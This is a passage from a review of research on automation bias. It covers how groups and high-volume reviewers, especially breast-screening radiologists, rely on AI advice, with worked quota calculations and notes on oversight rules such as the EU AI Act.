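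A rough calculation shows how much tiebreaking could matter. Suppose group members form their opinions independently and each leans towards wrong advice 53% of the time, as individuals did. Groups of three that followed their majority would accept wrong advice 54% of the time, hardly more often than individuals. Pairs that followed the AI whenever they disagreed would accept it 78% of the time. There were 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, so the overall rate would be about 65%, close to the 68% that Chiang and colleagues observed. For correct advice, the same calculation gives 77%, and the observed rate was 76%.

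This match doesn't prove that tiebreaking caused the increase, since people who talk to each other don't form independent opinions. But it shows that groups could rely more on an AI without any member trusting it more. Comparing pairs with groups of three would test the explanation. If tiebreaking is the cause, it might help to settle ties by looking at the evidence again or asking a third person who has not seen the AI's answer.

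Discussion did have some benefits. When groups correctly overruled the AI, their members were more confident in the decision than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white defendants, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. In an exploratory analysis, groups whose members had judged earlier cases in more varied ways relied less on the AI but were no more accurate.

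### Judging first and arguing with the AI

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which all group members made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, then discussed the case and voted. The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups and used a new AI that the researchers had deliberately trained on a biased sample.

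A devil's advocate is someone who argues against the prevailing view to make a group examine it. People often play the role unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are saying, and playing it can make them feel less accepted by the group. The researchers gave the role to a chatbot. In some groups the chatbot challenged the AI's prediction, and in others it challenged the majority's first opinion. In each case, it either asked three questions at the start or joined in throughout the discussion. A fifth set of groups had no chatbot.

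Groups with a chatbot that challenged the AI throughout the discussion were more accurate than groups without one (p = 0.047). However, none of the four chatbots tested significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing four chatbots with the control groups.

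It makes sense that such a chatbot would do little to expose bad advice in particular. It objected to the AI's prediction whether or not the prediction was right, so it could help only by making people look at the evidence again. Groups that argued with this chatbot wrote about 200 more words than groups without one. But much of what they could say about a defendant came from the same eight details, and no argument could reveal how that person would behave over the next two years, so d in the cost-benefit account was low.

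Arguing also had social drawbacks. Members of these groups were the most accurate but thought they had performed the worst. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 in groups without a chatbot. Some participants ignored the chatbot when it repeated itself. An employer who judged such a system by user satisfaction might remove the version that worked best.

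This experiment can't show whether judging first protects groups from wrong advice, because all the groups made independent first judgements. Comparing it with the 2023 experiment wouldn't show this either, because the AI, the cases and the way groups reached decisions all differed.

A direct test would give the same cases to individuals and groups and show the AI's advice either before or after everyone had written down an answer. Some groups would discuss each case, while others would only vote. Another condition could show people their colleagues' written opinions without any discussion, similar to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), where decision-makers saw peers' second opinions alongside an AI's recommendation. If voting on independent answers reduced how often people accepted wrong advice as much as discussion did, groups would not need discussion for that purpose.

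First judgements help a group only if members voice them. A junior doctor who doubts the software may keep quiet once a senior colleague has accepted its advice. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) examine whether a chatbot can help groups with unequal power by offering counterarguments. But they deal with pressure from other people, so they don't establish whether groups reject wrong advice from a decision aid more often.

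When a group is choosing between applicants, the chatbot in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) names a rival to the current favourite and points out the rival's overlooked strengths, using only facts about the applicants. This could help more than a general objection if one member knows something the others don't, but it would be less useful when everyone has the same incomplete information, as in the reoffending task.

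### When two AIs agree

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions and could change their first answer after seeing suggestions from two AIs. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams that had started with the right answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time.

This 10% measures something different from the 68% in Chiang and colleagues' 2023 experiment. The 10% covers only teams that were right to begin with, while the 68% includes cases in which the group would have been wrong without the AI. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that answering first protected the teams. The comparison also didn't include people working alone, so it can't show whether being in a team made a difference.

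Agreement from one AI could also keep a team from correcting a wrong answer. In these cases, teams failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. Teams that did well on the questions tended to rely on the AIs too little, while weaker teams tended to rely on them too much.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave individuals advice from one, three or five AIs. The number of AIs did not consistently change how much people relied on them, but unanimous advice increased overreliance, and a single dissenting AI reduced it.

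Agreement between two AIs, like agreement between two people, is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose two AIs answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 68% of cases, and their shared answer is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree, but their shared answer is right only 80% of the time. A team that sees them agree can't tell which case applies unless someone has compared their past mistakes.

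## Review jobs with many cases and little time for each

Many people who check automated decisions work through a queue. Content moderators judge posts that software has flagged, security analysts sort alerts, insurance staff review claims, and programmers read code that an AI has written. Workload, time pressure, fatigue and accountability can all affect these jobs at once. A daily quota also limits how thoroughly even a careful reviewer can check each case.

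Suppose a reviewer has to decide 400 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a full check of the aid's recommendation takes four minutes, the ratio of time needed to time available is 240/72, or 3.3. The reviewer can fully check at most 120 cases, and only by spending no time on the other 280. If opening and approving each unchecked case took 12 seconds, the maximum would fall to 105.

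If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases, 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who checks 120 cases at random will reach six of those errors on average and approve the other 14 unchecked. The table shows the results for other quotas and for a reviewer who checks the riskiest cases instead. In the table, the riskiest 120 cases are assumed to contain 15 of the 20 errors.

| Cases per day | Cases checked | Aid's errors | Errors reached | Errors approved unchecked |
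|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 at random | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 200 | 120 at random | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 120 | All | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 800 | 120 at random | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| 400 | The riskiest 120 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

A lower quota reduces the number of errors that get through, but it doesn't help the reviewer find more errors in a day, and the employer has to hire more reviewers or let cases wait. Two reviewers with 200 cases each would let eight of the 20 errors through, while one reviewer who checked the riskiest cases would let five through.

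In the 800-case row, the AI's output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same. More than twice as many errors get through, although the AI is as accurate as before. Developers face the same problem when their coding agents write code faster than they can read it.

All these figures are optimistic, because a check may not reveal the error. If checks reveal errors 80% of the time, the reviewer who reaches six errors corrects about five. A quota also makes people accountable for speed, and that kind of accountability reduced checking in the 2000 flight experiment.

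To aim checks at risky cases, reviewers need a way to recognize them. If they rank cases by the aid's own confidence, they will rarely see the errors it makes confidently. Checking a few low-risk cases at random helps reveal these errors, but slowly. A reviewer who checked ten cases a day from the 280 low-risk ones, which contain five errors, would come across one error about every six working days.

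### How people read mammograms in England

Little of the research on long, repetitive checking comes from real workplaces. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection as a task goes on, but knew of only four from workplaces: two on radar, one on baggage screening and one on breast screening. Breast screening also has large studies of AI, so it offers the best evidence on high-volume review.

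Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, studied 360 radiologists and other specialists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) at 46 English centres. Over a year, these readers examined about 1.2 million women's mammograms in batches with a median size of 35. A reader typically did two batches a day.

Readers took a median of 36 seconds per woman and a mean of 69 seconds. At the mean pace, eight hours of continuous reading would cover about 417 women, slightly more than the quota in the example. But the readers finished most cases in under a minute and could take longer over difficult ones. Whether a quota is too high depends on both the number of cases and how long a proper check takes.

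Two people read each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a group settles any disagreement. Both readers make their own decision, unlike the co-pilots in the student flight experiment. Their decisions aren't always fully independent, though, because the software at 30 of the 46 centres did not hide the first reader's decision from the second.

Readers must examine at least 5,000 cases a year, take an annual test and compare their results with their peers'. Centres report how many women they recall for further tests and how many cancers they find. They also review interval cancers, which are found through symptoms between screening rounds. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues list targets for accuracy but none for speed. This is mostly outcome accountability with regular feedback, as in the forecasting tournament, although readers may not learn of a missed cancer for years.

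### The trial of reading order

Both readers normally go through a batch in the same order. If they tire towards the end, they both perform worst on the same women's mammograms. The 2016 trial tested a simple remedy: having the second reader start from the other end. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial involved no AI, so it concerns fatigue and double reading, not automation bias.

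The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 percentage points lower to 0.04 higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, which is outside that interval, so this null result is much more informative than null results from small experiments on automation bias. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not get the planned reading, which would have slightly reduced any benefit.

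The remedy probably failed because readers' chance of detecting a cancer barely changed between the first case in a batch and the 40th. Over the same span, the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so in 2024 Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same data to examine sessions of up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break. Most readers need more than two hours for 200 cases. The share of cancers that readers caught still did not fall, even counting cancers diagnosed over the next three years, but the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the recall rate from 4.7% to 3.2%. Readers seem to have become more reluctant to recall women, and most of those they stopped recalling did not have cancer.

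In a Norwegian study, 148 radiologists found about 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women, but that Norwegian readers started from a different threshold, where the same change leads to more missed cancers. The Norwegians also read faster. The Norwegian study left out missed cancers, so it could not measure what share of all cancers the radiologists caught.

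English readers chose when to take breaks. Someone who felt tired after 60 cases could stop, so the results don't show what would happen if that person had to keep reading to meet a quota.

### Baggage and radar

In the baggage study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, one group of screeners at an international airport worked for 20 minutes, as usual, and another worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them. The researchers could count misses because airports routinely insert images of fake threats among the real bags. The two groups detected a similar share of the threats, but with only 22 screeners in total, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

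Detection declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate, so pace may matter as well as session length. This fits the laboratory finding that hurried people search luggage less thoroughly. Screeners in one undercover operation missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives, but that failure rate alone doesn't show how much fatigue, haste, poor training or well-hidden objects contributed.

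The two radar studies had conflicting results. A 1944 Royal Air Force report found that operators detected less after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. In a later study, 16 operators showed no decline when researchers mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic.

### Mammograms with AI advice

In laboratory conditions, wrong AI suggestions can make radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

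Reading with AI looks much better in the largest randomized trial in ordinary screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI sent each woman's mammograms to one reader or two, depending on her risk, and highlighted suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers.

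| | Standard double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by people | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Readings fell by 44%, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2, and readers with AI found a larger share of the cancers (p = 0.031). The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the rate with AI was not worse by more than the preset 20% margin.

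These results are compatible with the laboratory experiment. Screening trials count all women, and the AI is right about most of them. Readers could find more cancers overall but miss more of the ones the AI misses, the same pattern as in the 1999 flight experiment. To detect automation bias, researchers need to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 462,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and a group discussed any that either found suspicious. Radiologists could choose for each case whether to use AI software. The software labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" before anyone read them, and it raised an alert if a radiologist cleared an examination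 that it had rated highly suspicious.

The radiologists saw each alert after making their own judgement, and they did not accept it automatically. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Of the women involved, 204 turned out to have breast cancer.

Radiologists saw the AI's "normal" label before making their own judgement, so it could have discouraged them from looking carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the label and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert. However, the labelled examinations may have been easier, and the researchers could not measure reading times without the AI.

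The number of cancers gives a better clue. The AI assessed every woman, including those whose radiologists did not use its software:

| Women whose examinations the AI considered normal | Number | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI software | 154,891 | 20 |
| Neither radiologist used it | 107,164 | 25 |

At the second group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the first group instead of the 20 they found. We would expect this gap if the label made radiologists less careful, but it is only borderline statistically significant, and the two groups may have differed. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and switched to other software for the rest, and some who didn't use the AI software may have seen the label in their list of cases.

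The 204 cancers found after alerts outnumber the 16 that the "normal" label may have caused radiologists to miss. After adjusting for how radiologists chose their cases, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The study was not randomized, and some of its authors worked for the company that makes the AI. Still, its design suggests that keeping the alerts but hiding the "normal" label until the radiologist has decided could reduce the risk, though this would probably save less time.

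### Where an extra look finds most

A second reader finds cancers that the first misses, but the extra reading takes a lot of time. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, the first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers, who did not know the first decision, found 82 more. They also recalled another 530 women who did not have cancer. The second readers found one extra cancer for about every 1,200 readings, which would take 20 hours at a minute each.

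An extra review can find more cancers if it concentrates on risky cases. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested this in Aberdeen in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Two people first read each of 10,889 women's mammograms without seeing the AI's results. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three people looked again at her mammograms with the AI's marks. They reviewed 1,345 cases, most in 30 seconds or less, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers.

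Reviewing the same number of cleared women, chosen at random, would have found only one or two of those 11 cancers. The targeted reviews found one cancer per 122 cases. Because several people took part in each review, that is one cancer per 250 to 370 individual looks. The comparison with ordinary second reading is approximate because the women and the screening programmes differed.

The reviewers in Aberdeen also rejected 96% of the AI's suggestions, so they were not simply accepting them. They may even have rejected too many, because the earlier decision in each case was not to recall the woman. A group had already discussed four of the 11 cancers and decided against recall. Only follow-up will show how many cancers the reviewers still missed.

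de Vries and colleagues also calculated that using the AI as the second reader for many low-risk cases, while keeping the extra reviews, could reduce readings by up to 31%. That figure comes from a simulation in which people read just as carefully when the AI is their partner. The Berlin experiments give some reason to doubt this, because people checked less when they believed someone else shared the job.

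A risk ranking also has to work where people use it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of how well AI separates women with cancer from those without. Given one woman from each group, the AI scored the woman with cancer higher 89% of the time on average, but the figure for a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the thresholds of Google's system needed adjusting when researchers tried it at 12 British sites. In the quota example, a poorly adjusted ranking could move errors out of the 120 cases that the reviewer checks.

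Fewer readings may also free less time than managers expect. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve that. But assessing a recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, compared with a minute for a reading. By their figures, the saving would disappear if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%. Radiologists who accept too many of the AI's false alarms could therefore end up with less time than before.

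In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Rules about reviewers' time

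Some rules already limit how long reviewers can work without a break. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024), European Union rules on aviation security give baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and British guidance on cervical screening provides for one every 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers argue against similar limits in breast screening, because readers raised more false alarms after a break and did not miss more cancers in long sessions, but they do not assume the same is true of other jobs.

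Limits on session length don't control the pace between breaks, so a baggage screener can take every required break and still have only three seconds for each bag. Some guidance does address pace. Hovda and colleagues cite an earlier edition of the European breast-screening guidelines, which recommended reading 60 examinations an hour. A manager could treat such a figure as a limit, which would protect time for checking, or as a target, which would reduce it.

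The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias and to override the system. Organizations that use these systems must also give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. Time could reasonably count as support, since a reviewer who understands automation bias still can't do a four-minute check in 72 seconds. Hovda and colleagues note that the Act's procedures for human oversight still need defining, and that the definition might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

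The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

American policymakers also rely on human review as a safeguard. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this review can become a formality when officials have little time and must meet productivity targets. He proposes that agencies test whether reviewers can realistically examine the AI's output under time pressure, and whether they still notice its failures after using it for a long time. His article is an opinion piece without field data on quotas, but employers could run both tests.

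For the first test, an employer could time a sample of full checks and compare the result with the time the quota allows. For the second, it could use the airports' method and insert cases in which the AI's recommendation is known to be wrong, provided no real decision depends on them. It could then randomly assign reviewers to different quotas and measure how many more of these errors they accept as the pace rises. For comparison, some reviewers should judge the same cases at each pace without seeing the recommendation.
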